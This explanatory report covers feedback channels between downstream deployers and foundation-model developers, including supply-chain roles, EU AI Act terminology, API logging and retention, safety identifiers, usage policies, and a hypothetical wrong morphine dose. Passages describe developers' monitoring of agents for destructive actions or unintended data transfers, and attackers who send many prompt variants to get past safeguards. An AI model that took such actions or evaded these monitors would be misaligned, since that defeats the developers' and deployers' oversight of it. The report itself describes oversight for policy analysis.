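# Feedback from downstream deployers to foundation model developers

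## The companies between a model and its users, and how reports of harm can reach the developer

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt or build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Few companies can afford to train one, but many more sell products built on them, such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants, homework helpers and tools for doctors. Users of these products often don't know which company trained the model, and that company usually doesn't know who the users are.

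When a product built on another company's model does harm, the model's developer has the power to correct the model for everyone who builds on it, but may never hear what happened. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Model developers are upstream of the companies that build on their models, so reports of harm have to travel upstream to reach them.

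### From developer to end user

The developer is the company that trained the model and offers it to others. The host runs the model on its computers, and may be the developer itself or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and host. A deployer builds a product on the model and offers it to customers. The deployer's software sends text to the host and receives the model's answers through an API, an interface for programs. Some deployers sell to professional users, which are organisations such as clinics or law firms that use the product in their work. The end user is the person who uses the product or is affected by it.

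Sometimes there is another company between the deployer and the host, a model-access intermediary such as a router or gateway through which customers reach models directly. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, anyone who runs such a platform for OpenAI's models must first get OpenAI's review and approval. An application that only uses an OpenAI model to power its features does not need that approval. An intermediary matters for feedback because it may be the developer's direct customer, which leaves the company that built the harmful product one step further from the developer.

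One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, as Cen and colleagues note, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Complaints about ChatGPT therefore start with the model's developer, unlike complaints about the same model in another company's app. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude, which people use through Anthropic's website, the API, or other companies' products such as the coding tool Cursor. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, version, access route and user's location to fix a problem. Most of the reporting systems the researchers surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

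Nobody has a full list of which organisations build on which models. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers, ran automated searches over more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations with some tie to the AI industry (4,520 after dropping those that rarely appeared). That total includes chipmakers, investors and universities, so it isn't a count of deployers. It also leaves out private deals, and a small firm that uses a model in its booking system is unlikely to appear in a press release.

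### The word "deployer"

People in this field use terms inconsistently, "deployer" most of all. In this report, a deployer is a company that builds and offers a product on another company's model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act instead defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. The Act defines a provider as one who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. So when a clinic buys an app, the clinic is the deployer under the Act, although it built nothing, and the app company and the company that trained the model are both providers.

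| Role | Term in the EU AI Act | Other terms in use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | provider of a general-purpose AI model | model provider, upstream developer |
| Deployer | provider of an AI system; downstream provider | operator (Anthropic), Customer (OpenAI) |
| Professional user | deployer | user (an earlier text of the Act) |
| End user | not a deployer if the use is personal | End User (OpenAI) |

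The Act's term "deployer" was unusual even in EU law. Yesiltuna (2026) found only one earlier use, in a non-binding recital of the Payment Services Directive. "Operator" is also ambiguous, since the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur uses it for both providers and deployers under the Act, while Anthropic uses it only for companies that build on its models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) refer to a "Customer" and the Customer's "End Users".

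*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for a company that modifies a model, either by fine-tuning (further training on its own data) or by scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools or extra steps). The term excludes companies that use a model as it is, so a deployer may not be a downstream developer. The distinction is unclear because a good deal of ordinary app-building looks like scaffolding. Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act can also be unclear. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control an organization must have over an outside firm's development of its system to be the provider.

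### How far each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that different companies control the production, deployment and use of an AI system, and typically no single company controls the whole. Each can generally identify the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step beyond. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". The developer may not know the settings in which people use its model, and the deployer typically has no access to the model's internals.

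*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an ordinary customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client's software team adds safety filters and company knowledge. Each user's history also shapes the answers. Each party sees and controls roughly the part it manages. *Position is Power* (2025) applies this point to system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a model's answers, and says that each organisation in the chain can add its own but can see only its own. That seems slightly too strong where the developer is also the host, because the deployer's instructions pass through the developer's machines. Whether anyone there can read them depends on what the host logs and how long it keeps the logs.

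*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal account, treating the chain as a graph in which every dataset or model is a node, with an arrow from each component to whatever someone makes out of it. If a company with component *v* knows its ancestors only up to *m* arrows back, it cannot see interactions among components further back. Control over *v* is "*m*-dispersed" when somebody can change components within *m* steps upstream in a way that no change to how *v* is made could reverse. In the paper's example, one firm trains a language model, and another company fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals for an app that summarises doctors' visits. If the first firm updates its model, the app may start to behave differently, and the app company may have no way to restore the old behaviour.

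These definitions look upstream, from the product towards its ingredients. For feedback it is the mirror image that counts, a developer trying to see downstream. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, work through a hypothetical hospital case that shows it well:

1. A company updates its speech-to-text model. The model improves overall but gets worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them.
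2. The faulty text goes into patients' records.
3. A second company's model reads those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates get worse, and doctors respond less to patients at high risk.
4. Several hospitals drop the sepsis product.

The speech company may never learn that it caused any of this, and the sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists. The study calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, because each company can plausibly blame another part of the chain. In one of the market arrangements the study considers, the company that runs the records system is best placed to notice the problem, because it can observe both the models' behaviour and what happens in the clinic. The case is invented, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how often one happens.

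According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies in the chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, "most likely" for reasons of confidentiality. But some risks arise only when several companies' components work together, so there may be nothing to share until someone uses the product.

### What a feedback channel is

A feedback channel is any route by which information about a product's behaviour or harm reaches the developer of the model inside it. To specify a channel, we need to know who observes the problem, what exactly they observe, whom they tell, whether they have to tell them, and what the recipient then does. A channel that receives many reports is still a poor one if nobody reads them, but the recipient's response is easy to overlook.

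Channels to the developer fall into four kinds, according to who sends the information. In the first, the developer itself inspects the traffic through its API. It can see the text going in and out, if someone keeps that text, but not what a person did with the answer. Cobbe and colleagues say that such technical monitoring gives some view of only one or two steps along the chain.

Deployers can report harm to the developer. Their reports could be the most useful of all, because deployers hear their own customers' complaints and know how they built the product. A contract may require them to report, or they may write to the developer's customer support.

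Outsiders such as end users, clinics, and researchers testing the product can report harm. They may have seen it directly, but they first have to work out whose model is involved, and most are volunteers.

Reports of harm can also reach the developer through a regulator or the press. A regulator may learn of an event because a company was legally required to report it, and then question the developer. The developer's staff may also read about an event in a published news story.

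What a report describes matters as much as who sends it, and people often confuse misuse, flaws and incidents. Misuse is the use of a product for a purpose the developer forbids, such as when a fraudster has a marketing app write scam emails. The app may be working as intended. A flaw, as Longpre and colleagues define it, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. If a homework app tells a child that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, it has a flaw, even if no child has tried it. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as when a child mixes the two and ends up in hospital.

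The categories overlap. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as their broadest term, covering problems with or without malice, whether or not they have caused harm yet. Keeping the cases separate is still useful, because a search for rule-breakers would miss the homework app, where the child who asked the question broke no rule.

### Supply links read backwards

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023) is an early map of who builds on whom. As of 16 March 2023, it held 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. Each entry's card had fields for how its makers monitor downstream use and how people should report downstream problems. The links show how a product was built, and following them backwards shows the path that feedback would take to the source.

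For many entries, the annotators couldn't find a mechanism for sending feedback to the developer, so they wrote "none". They reasoned that a form they couldn't find would be too obscure for consumers too. Exceptions included GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whose card pointed to a feedback form.

Bommasani and colleagues drew a comparison with the car industry, where established rules force a recall if a batch of brakes turns out to be substandard. If cars from several manufacturers develop the same fault, investigators can trace it to the part they share. The US road safety agency runs a hotline for complaints, and its recalls under a 1966 law had covered more than 390 million cars. Bommasani and colleagues knew of no comparable body for foundation models. They expected large partners to talk to developers in private, and thought that Khan Academy, an education provider that used GPT-4,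 probably discussed its users' problems with OpenAI. They saw end users as worst off, because they had no dependable way to reach the upstream company and be taken seriously.

That was in 2023, and several developers now run public reporting forms. Even with better forms, faults are harder to trace in AI products than in cars. A brake is still identifiable after it is fitted to a car, but in *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues liken AI components to ingredients in a blended soup, where nobody can easily tell what each one contributed. A report may therefore reach the developer intact without showing whether the model was at fault.

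### A wrong dose

Suppose a company sells clinics an app that gives advice on medication. The app runs on a developer's model, which the company accesses through a cloud host. A doctor enters a patient's details and asks what dose of morphine to give. The patient's kidneys work poorly, which calls for caution and usually a smaller dose, but the app displays the standard dose for an adult with healthy kidneys. The doctor follows this advice. The patient's breathing slows dangerously overnight, and by morning they are in intensive care.

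| Party | What they know the next day | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and family | The patient became very ill after a painkiller | That an app played any part |
| Clinic (professional user) | The injury, the dose, what the doctor typed and what the app displayed | Probably which model is inside the app; whether other clinics got similar answers |
| App company (deployer) | Which model it uses, its own instructions and drug tables, and the exchange itself if it kept a record | That anyone came to harm, unless the clinic has called |
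| Cloud host | That the app company's account sent a request and received an answer; the wording only if the host stores it | That there was a patient at risk, let alone an injury |
| Developer | At most, that its model handled some traffic through the host | The dose, the clinic and the injury, and possibly that the app exists |

Nobody in the table knows the cause yet. The model may have overlooked the kidney result. The app's software may have dropped that result before sending the request, or supplied an outdated drug table. The doctor may also have typed the figure into the wrong box. To find out, someone would have to compare the clinic's account of the injury with the app company's records and then test the model, perhaps with the developer's help.

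A search for misuse would probably miss the exchange, which looks like a routine query followed by a plausible number. OpenAI, for example, prohibits tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also prohibits automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. In this case, a doctor asked the question and made the decision.

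The most direct way for people to report the harm is for the clinic to tell the app company, which then tells the developer, possibly through the host's support desk. The doctor has seen both the answer and the injury, but may only note them in the clinic's own records instead of telling the app company. Contracts and, in the EU, each company's legal role determine whether anyone has to pass the report on. If the clinic does report the problem, the app company can add a warning about kidney function, confirm that the app now shows a lower dose, and close the complaint without telling the developer. That makes its own customers safer, but if the fault was in the model, another company's app may still give the same answer.

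## What a developer can see of products built on its model

Suppose the company behind the medication app sends its requests straight to the developer's API rather than through a cloud host. The developer sees the most under this arrangement. Its servers handle everything the app sends to the model and every answer the model returns. In principle, the developer could notice the bad morphine advice before the clinic does, but it almost certainly wouldn't, because the exchange looks routine and the injury comes later.

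*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides what people can learn about AI products after release into three types. The host usually holds integration information, such as which industries use a model and how heavily. The company that built the application usually holds usage information, such as whether a request concerns therapy or screening job applicants. No party holds information about incidents and wider effects by default, so someone has to gather it from incident reports, surveys of affected people or economic statistics. A developer that runs its own API is also the host, so it has the first type and much of the second, but it needs the third to learn about harm.

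### One request from start to finish

The app first assembles the request into one long text for the model, although the doctor sees a form with boxes for age, weight and kidney function. The text opens with the system prompt, in which the app company tells the model to advise clinicians on doses. A page that the app has looked up in a drug table might follow, and then the doctor's question.

Each API request carries a secret key that ties it to the app company's account. From the account, the developer can see who pays, which models they use and how much they use them. OpenAI classifies account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests as "system data", which it treats separately from the customer's content.

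Programs called classifiers then score the text and sort it into categories, such as harmless chemistry homework and a probable attempt to make a weapon. OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk and sometimes holds back the start of an answer while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the user gets no answer.

If nothing stops the request, the app receives its answer and the developer may store the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs can contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' scores. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer opts in, so by default the bad morphine answer won't be used to correct the next model either.

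Anthropic blocks its staff by default from reading stored conversations with its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do so. They would have no reason to open a conversation because of a routine question about morphine.

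In the last stage, enforcement, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning if an account repeatedly triggers high risk levels. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the account's access to the model. Nobody checks at any stage whether the model's answer, such as a drug dose, was correct.

OpenAI now runs one system that looks for signs that a model has misread its instructions. *Misalignment monitoring* covers agents, which are models that take actions such as moving data or deleting files. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and it can stop the conversation. Deployers can subscribe to alerts, which OpenAI's *Safety* reference sorts into possible unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, and "other". A flag does not prove that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. The review also runs alongside the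 agent's work, so the agent may already have deleted files when the alert arrives.

Coverage depends on which API the deployer uses. OpenAI monitors requests sent through its Responses API in this way, but applies only its other safety checks to those sent through its Chat Completions API. Even with the Responses API, a wrong dose in a written answer doesn't fit any of the named categories.

### Codes that stand for end users

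A deployer may serve thousands of users through a single account. If one teenager keeps asking a homework app how to make a nerve agent, a developer that sees only the account has to choose between tolerating the requests and cutting off the whole app.

OpenAI lets deployers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that shows which user the request came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make the code by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns text into a string that is always the same for the same input and is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, deployers can use a code for the session instead. OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but doesn't require them.

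If a deployer sends an identifier for each user, the developer can group that user's requests, tell the deployer which user caused a problem, and block that user alone. OpenAI currently blocks individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, but it can't yet unblock an individual identifier. The deployer has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It also has to send the identifier separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces, because an identifier sent through one doesn't carry over to the others.

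The code doesn't give the developer the user's name or contact details. Someone who uses two apps will normally look like two unrelated people, unless both companies hash the same email address in the same way. Anyone who already has the address could then compute the code too, so a plain hash doesn't make the user anonymous.

Anthropic is testing a more detailed record, *User Profiles*, in which a company can register either an end user of its product or another company to which it resells access to Claude. Anthropic labels the second kind of profile "passthrough". A passthrough profile would at least show Anthropic that the reseller is supplying a separate company. The reseller provides details such as the country, and Anthropic doesn't verify them.

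Intermediaries can alter or redirect the user codes that deployers send. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the router mixes a deployer's user code into a hashed identity and forwards that instead of the original. If the deployer sends no code, all its users share one identity, and one user's violation can get the whole account blocked. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says that its gateway forwards the deployer's code to whichever company serves the request, so the code goes to Amazon if Amazon hosts the model.

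All these codes help a developer find users who misuse its model. Someone reporting harm needs to find a particular answer, and the IDs attached to each request and response are more useful for that. OpenAI advises deployers to keep these IDs when its monitor stops an agent. The app company could use the same kind of ID to point the developer to the morphine exchange, if the developer still has a record of it.

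### A hundred violations in ten million requests

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. For example, if 100 of a developer's 10 million requests broke its rules, a classifier that caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests would flag 95 violations and about 10,000 harmless requests.

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
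|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 |

Of the 10,095 flags, 95 point to a real violation, or about 0.9%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need more than eight working weeks to find the 95. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would help a lot, but about 91% of the flags would still be false.

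Developers can interpret flags more reliably by looking at several requests from the same person. Under the same assumptions, a person who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. Twenty flags in 50 requests are much stronger evidence, because 20 people who each sent 50 harmless requests would get about one false flag in total. This is a good reason to act on repeated flags, as OpenAI does, and to want both user identifiers and stored text.

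Mistakes don't occur at random, although the calculation assumes they do. A toxicology teacher, for example, may trigger the same false alarm every day. A developer could train a classifier to spot wrong doses, but the same calculation would apply. The developer's reviewers would also need to know the right dose for each patient, which is much harder than recognising a request for a bomb recipe.

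### Who keeps the text, and for how long

Many business customers don't want the developer to keep their text. Under zero data retention, the host stores neither the prompt nor the response after answering a request. OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval for this. Customers can also ask for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all content out of the abuse logs but still lets some API features store data they need to work. Customers on either arrangement are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Under both, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them manually.

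Developers keep very little data from some functions, even without a special agreement. OpenAI, for example, lists no abuse monitoring retention for its speech-to-text service. If transcripts got worse after a model update, as at the hypothetical hospital, the developer would have no abuse monitoring log to search.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring data from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be stored for at least 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention. The rule applies to models whose abilities create a higher risk if people misuse them, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* has listed Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since November 9.

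In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule.

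The contrast has since narrowed. Anthropic announced its own system for keeping monitoring data in the customer's cloud account in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and plans to roll it out in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use zero data retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may offer the same to their business customers. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then store their text encrypted, without human review, or keep flagged text for its staff to read if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

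What a developer can see depends as much on how customers reach the model as on which model they use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry on Azure. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon has that role. Google's cloud offers both arrangements, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. The 30-day rule applies to a Covered Model on all these platforms, but on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform (Vertex, in Vercel's documentation) the stored text stays with the cloud company. So a log of the morphine exchange may exist for 30 days where the developer can't see it.

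| Route | Who stores the text, and for how long | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | Text, scores, account data, any user codes |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Nobody at OpenAI, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse | Text only while processing it; automated safety signals; account data |
| Anthropic's API, Covered Models | Anthropic, at least 30 days by default | Text, but staff can read it only through controlled review |
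| Anthropic's API, zero data retention | Nobody, except that Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to 2 years | Text while processing it; flagged text; account data |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic is the data processor; at least 30 days for Covered Models by default | Much the same as on Anthropic's own API |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, under its own terms; at least 30 days for Covered Models by default | No direct access to the stored text |
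| Claude on Google's cloud, Google-managed | Google, under its own terms; at least 30 days for Covered Models by default | No direct access to the stored text |
| Router or gateway | Depends on the intermediary and on the host behind it | Depends on the host; perhaps a hashed code in place of a known deployer |
| Open weights on a rented server or cloud service | The host or the deployer, if either chooses to | Nothing, unless somebody sends it |
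| Open weights on the deployer's own machines | The deployer, if it chooses to | Nothing, unless the deployer sends it |

Anthropic's documents differ on the default retention period for its other models. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a general limit of 30 days for deleting API inputs and outputs. According to the newer API documentation, Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for Covered Models.

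A developer can see least of how its model is used when the weights are open. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting an open-weight model still processes the usage data, so someone could collect it from a few large firms. If deployers and individuals run the model on their own hardware, the data is spread across many small hosts.

Keeping logs for thirty days gives a developer enough time to catch someone who is attacking its model this week, but reports of harm can take longer. The morphine patient falls ill overnight, but if the clinic's internal inquiry takes six weeks, the developer will have deleted an ordinary log before anyone asks for it. The log won't have been kept longer, because the classifiers had no reason to flag the exchange.

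### What the log can't show

If the report arrives in time, a member of the developer's staff can open the log and find a question about morphine and a fluent answer with a plausible number. They can draw different conclusions depending on where the mistake was made, but the log may not show that.

| What went wrong | What the log contains | How the answer looks |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooked the kidney result | The result, and a dose that ignores it | Wrong, to a reader who knows the drug |
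| The app dropped the kidney result before sending | A question with no kidney result | Reasonable, though the model might have asked |
| The app supplied an outdated drug table | The old table, and a dose that follows it | Faithful to its source |
| The doctor typed the figure into the wrong box | A missing or misleading figure | Reasonable for the patient described |

Only the first case is plainly the model's fault, and only its log contains a clear mistake. In the other cases, the developer could test the model repeatedly on the logged text and find little to fix.

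The app can also change the answer after the model produces it. Suppose the model adds "reduce the dose if kidney function is poor", and the app cuts the sentence to fit a small screen. The developer's log now contains a warning that the doctor never saw. A deployer's safety filter can also block a bad answer before it harms anyone, while the log still shows the answer as though somebody had read it.

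Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of such steps a "cascade" and distinguish the ways a component can alter what passes through it. Some components, such as a document search, add information. Others change how the model behaves, bring in details about the user, suppress content, or alter how an answer looks. A component that works correctly on its own can still cause problems when combined with others.

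Their example is a hypothetical mental health chatbot for a company's employees. A worker writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service mistakes the combined messages for a mental health crisis. An open-weight model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. The outside service's log would show alarming messages and a defensible judgment, while the developer of the open-weight model would have no log.

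*Caught in the Cascade*, an earlier paper by Neumann and Singh, applies the idea to medicine. A doctor's question may pass through a privacy filter, a program that standardises medical terms and a search for background documents before it reaches the model. The doctor may not know that any of these exist, and the developer receives the processed text without seeing what the doctor typed.

The developer also can't see inside tools that run on the deployer's computers. The model sends such a tool an instruction and gets a result back, and the developer can see only the instruction and the returned text. Anthropic's documentation lists several of these tools, including a memory tool whose stored notes stay under the deployer's control. If the app's dose calculator has a bug, the developer sees a wrong number but not the bug that produced it.

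### Counting topics without reading conversations

Developers can also learn about products by studying traffic in bulk. Anthropic's best-known method is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups conversations with similar summaries.
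3. Claude gives each group a title and a short description. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, because these might identify somebody.
4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse without opening a conversation.

The researchers ran Clio on one million conversations from Claude's free and paid consumer plans. They also tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good evidence that Clio can describe what people talk about, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether Claude's answers were correct.

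The consumer study mostly left out other companies' products. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on some of the traffic through its own API, and restricted the results to authorised staff. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sampled one million transcripts from API customers. About 44% of the API traffic involved computing and mathematical tasks, compared with 36% on Claude's own website and apps. Customers handed a task over to Claude, instead of working through it with the model, in 77% of the API transcripts, compared with about half on the website.

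These results matter for feedback because when a customer hands over a whole task, there may be no person in the exchange to object to a bad answer. A consumer sometimes writes back to complain about a wrong answer, and the complaint becomes part of the conversation, whereas a program usually passes the wrong answer on.

In the medication case, a study like this might place the morphine question in a group about dosing advice for clinicians. If the developer had assumed that hardly anyone used its model for prescribing, it could then test the model on harder dosing questions. But the study would miss the app company's requests if they went through Amazon, and grouping conversations can hide a single unusual case. The injury wouldn't appear in any group because it happened after the conversation ended.

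Outside researchers have begun to get some access to this kind of data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which the company worked with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outside researchers may ask questions that a developer wouldn't think of or wouldn't want to ask, but they too start from what people typed.

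### The case for seeing less

A patient whose kidney results pass through the medication app has probably never heard of the developer. If the developer stores those results, one more company could leak them or face a court order to hand them over. Stein and colleagues also worry that data on who uses AI for what could reveal commercial opportunities to competitors. A deployer has particular reason to care about this if the developer sells a rival product.

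Anthropic heard similar objections from more than 100 business customers. If another company holds their sensitive data, these businesses have to tell their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. Limits on sharing drug-safety reports are a problem for feedback because these reports often record harm.

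The developers reply that some misuse can't be detected by looking at one request at a time. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. The use of stolen login details is also hard to spot without comparing today's traffic with last week's. OpenAI agrees that patterns matter, so the two companies mainly disagree about who should hold the text while a program searches it. Both are selling to the customers whose objections they are answering, and neither announcement gives figures on how much misuse the new systems catch.

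Tetali, who works on privacy systems at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the conflict is partly technical. Tetali thinks that encryption and confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data even from the people running the machine, can improve both privacy and safety, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

The reply is a persuasive argument for storing text to catch misuse, but a much weaker one for storing it to find harm. The developer wouldn't have learned about the morphine patient from another month of logs. Stored text becomes valuable once somebody has reported an injury, because an engineer can then rerun the exact request and see whether the model makes the same mistake. The engineer can't do that with an alert that gives only a category and a severity.

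The deployer's copy of the exchange would be just as useful, and the new systems make deployers more likely to have one. They also give the deployer a fuller warning than the developer gets. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's customers can investigate alerts in their own records and choose what to share. The developer therefore depends more on what deployers choose, or are required by contract, to tell it.

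## What usage policies and contracts make deployers disclose

A deployer that starts using a developer's API accepts a usage policy and a contract. The usage policy lists prohibited uses of the models. The contract covers matters such as payment, confidentiality and lawsuits, and usually makes the policy binding. OpenAI's usage policies, its service terms and the 2025 text of its standard contract do not require a deployer to tell the developer when the deployer's product hurts someone, nor does Anthropic's usage policy.

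### Complying, asking, answering and telling

Usage policies and contracts impose many duties on deployers, but only a notice duty, an obligation to report an event without being asked, can alert the developer to harm it hasn't heard about. A deployer can comply with a rule, such as having a doctor check medical advice, for years without telling the developer anything. A deployer that must seek approval describes its plans in advance, so the developer learns that the product exists but not how it later behaves. A duty to answer questions can bring out the details of an injury, but only if the developer already suspects something and knows whom to ask.

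The table shows where these duties appear in OpenAI's usage policies, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as of late November 2026, and OpenAI's Services Agreement, its standard contract with businesses.

| Document | Comply | Seek approval | Answer questions | Give notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Yes | For giving others direct access to models; for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses; for exceptions to some rules | No | No |
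| Anthropic's usage policy | Yes | For training other models on Claude's outputs; for deliberately getting round safeguards | No | No, only a request |
| OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025) | Yes | For public statements about the business relationship | Only to help with a lawsuit | Of unauthorised access; of a lawsuit, if the customer wants OpenAI to cover it |

Anthropic's commercial terms, the contract for business customers, require those customers to answer its reasonable requests for information. If a clinic complained to Anthropic about a wrong morphine dose from a customer's app, Anthropic could use this clause to ask the customer for the conversation and the app's drug table. In principle, Anthropic could also ask every medical customer about injuries once a year, but it would need to know which customers are medical, and they might dispute that such a broad request is reasonable.

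### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

OpenAI once asked to see applications before they launched. The changelog at the end of its usage policies goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it didn't permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case, and by November it kept a list of uses it almost always approved. In 2022 it reorganised the rules under the title "App Review" and then sorted them by category of application.

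On October 25, 2022, OpenAI stopped making companies wait for approval before launching their applications. Companies still had to register them, but could launch immediately if they followed the policies. On November 9, OpenAI dropped the registration requirement too and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. It released ChatGPT three weeks later.

| Period | What an ordinary app company had to do | What OpenAI could learn from it |
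|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | Submit the app and wait for approval | That the app existed and what it was meant to do, before launch |
| October 25 to November 9, 2022 | Submit the app, without waiting | Much the same, but possibly after launch |
| November 2022 to November 2026 | Open an account and follow the policies | Account details and API traffic |
| Since November 20, 2026 | The same, unless it gives others direct access to the models | The same, plus whatever intermediaries reveal when they apply |

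Registration had given OpenAI a list of the products built on its models. If a clinic had reported the morphine injury and named the app, OpenAI could have looked up the account behind it. If the model was then found to be at fault, OpenAI could have warned the developers of the other medical apps on the list. The list wouldn't have revealed the injury without such a report.

There are good arguments for monitoring API traffic instead. An application form describes what a company plans to build, and a company that registers a note-taking tool can add dosing advice a year later. Traffic shows what the product does now. Manual review also takes more staff as customers increase, and every honest company has to wait while OpenAI looks for the few dishonest ones. OpenAI called the October 2022 change a move to an "outcomes-based approach", but by November it had given up its list of products without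 gaining a way to hear about injuries.

It could have kept the list and dropped only the approval, as it did for those two weeks in 2022. A short registration form would have taken deployers little effort, though somebody would have had to keep the entries up to date.

OpenAI has since brought back approval requirements for some customers. Routers and other model-access intermediaries have needed approval since November 20, 2026, as have national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. OpenAI can also grant a partner an exception to some of its other rules after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. This is far more than it has to know about an ordinary customer. Anthropic similarly invites some customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences to apply for looser safeguards. Both companies therefore learn most about customers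 who want something unusual, while the developer of a medication app that stays within the standard rules doesn't have to describe it to either company.

The rule on intermediaries could still help to trace a product. When OpenAI reviews a router, it can ask how the router identifies its own customers and whether it passes on their user codes, but the policy doesn't make either a condition of approval. The scope of the exemption for ordinary apps is also unclear. An app with a menu of models and an empty chat box offers something close to direct access, and OpenAI would have to decide whether its maker counts as an intermediary.

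### Anthropic tells deployers to inform the patient

Anthropic's usage policy applies to everyone who sends text to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud company, an authorised reseller or another company's product. An app company that gets Claude through Amazon has to follow the policy even if it has never dealt with Anthropic directly.

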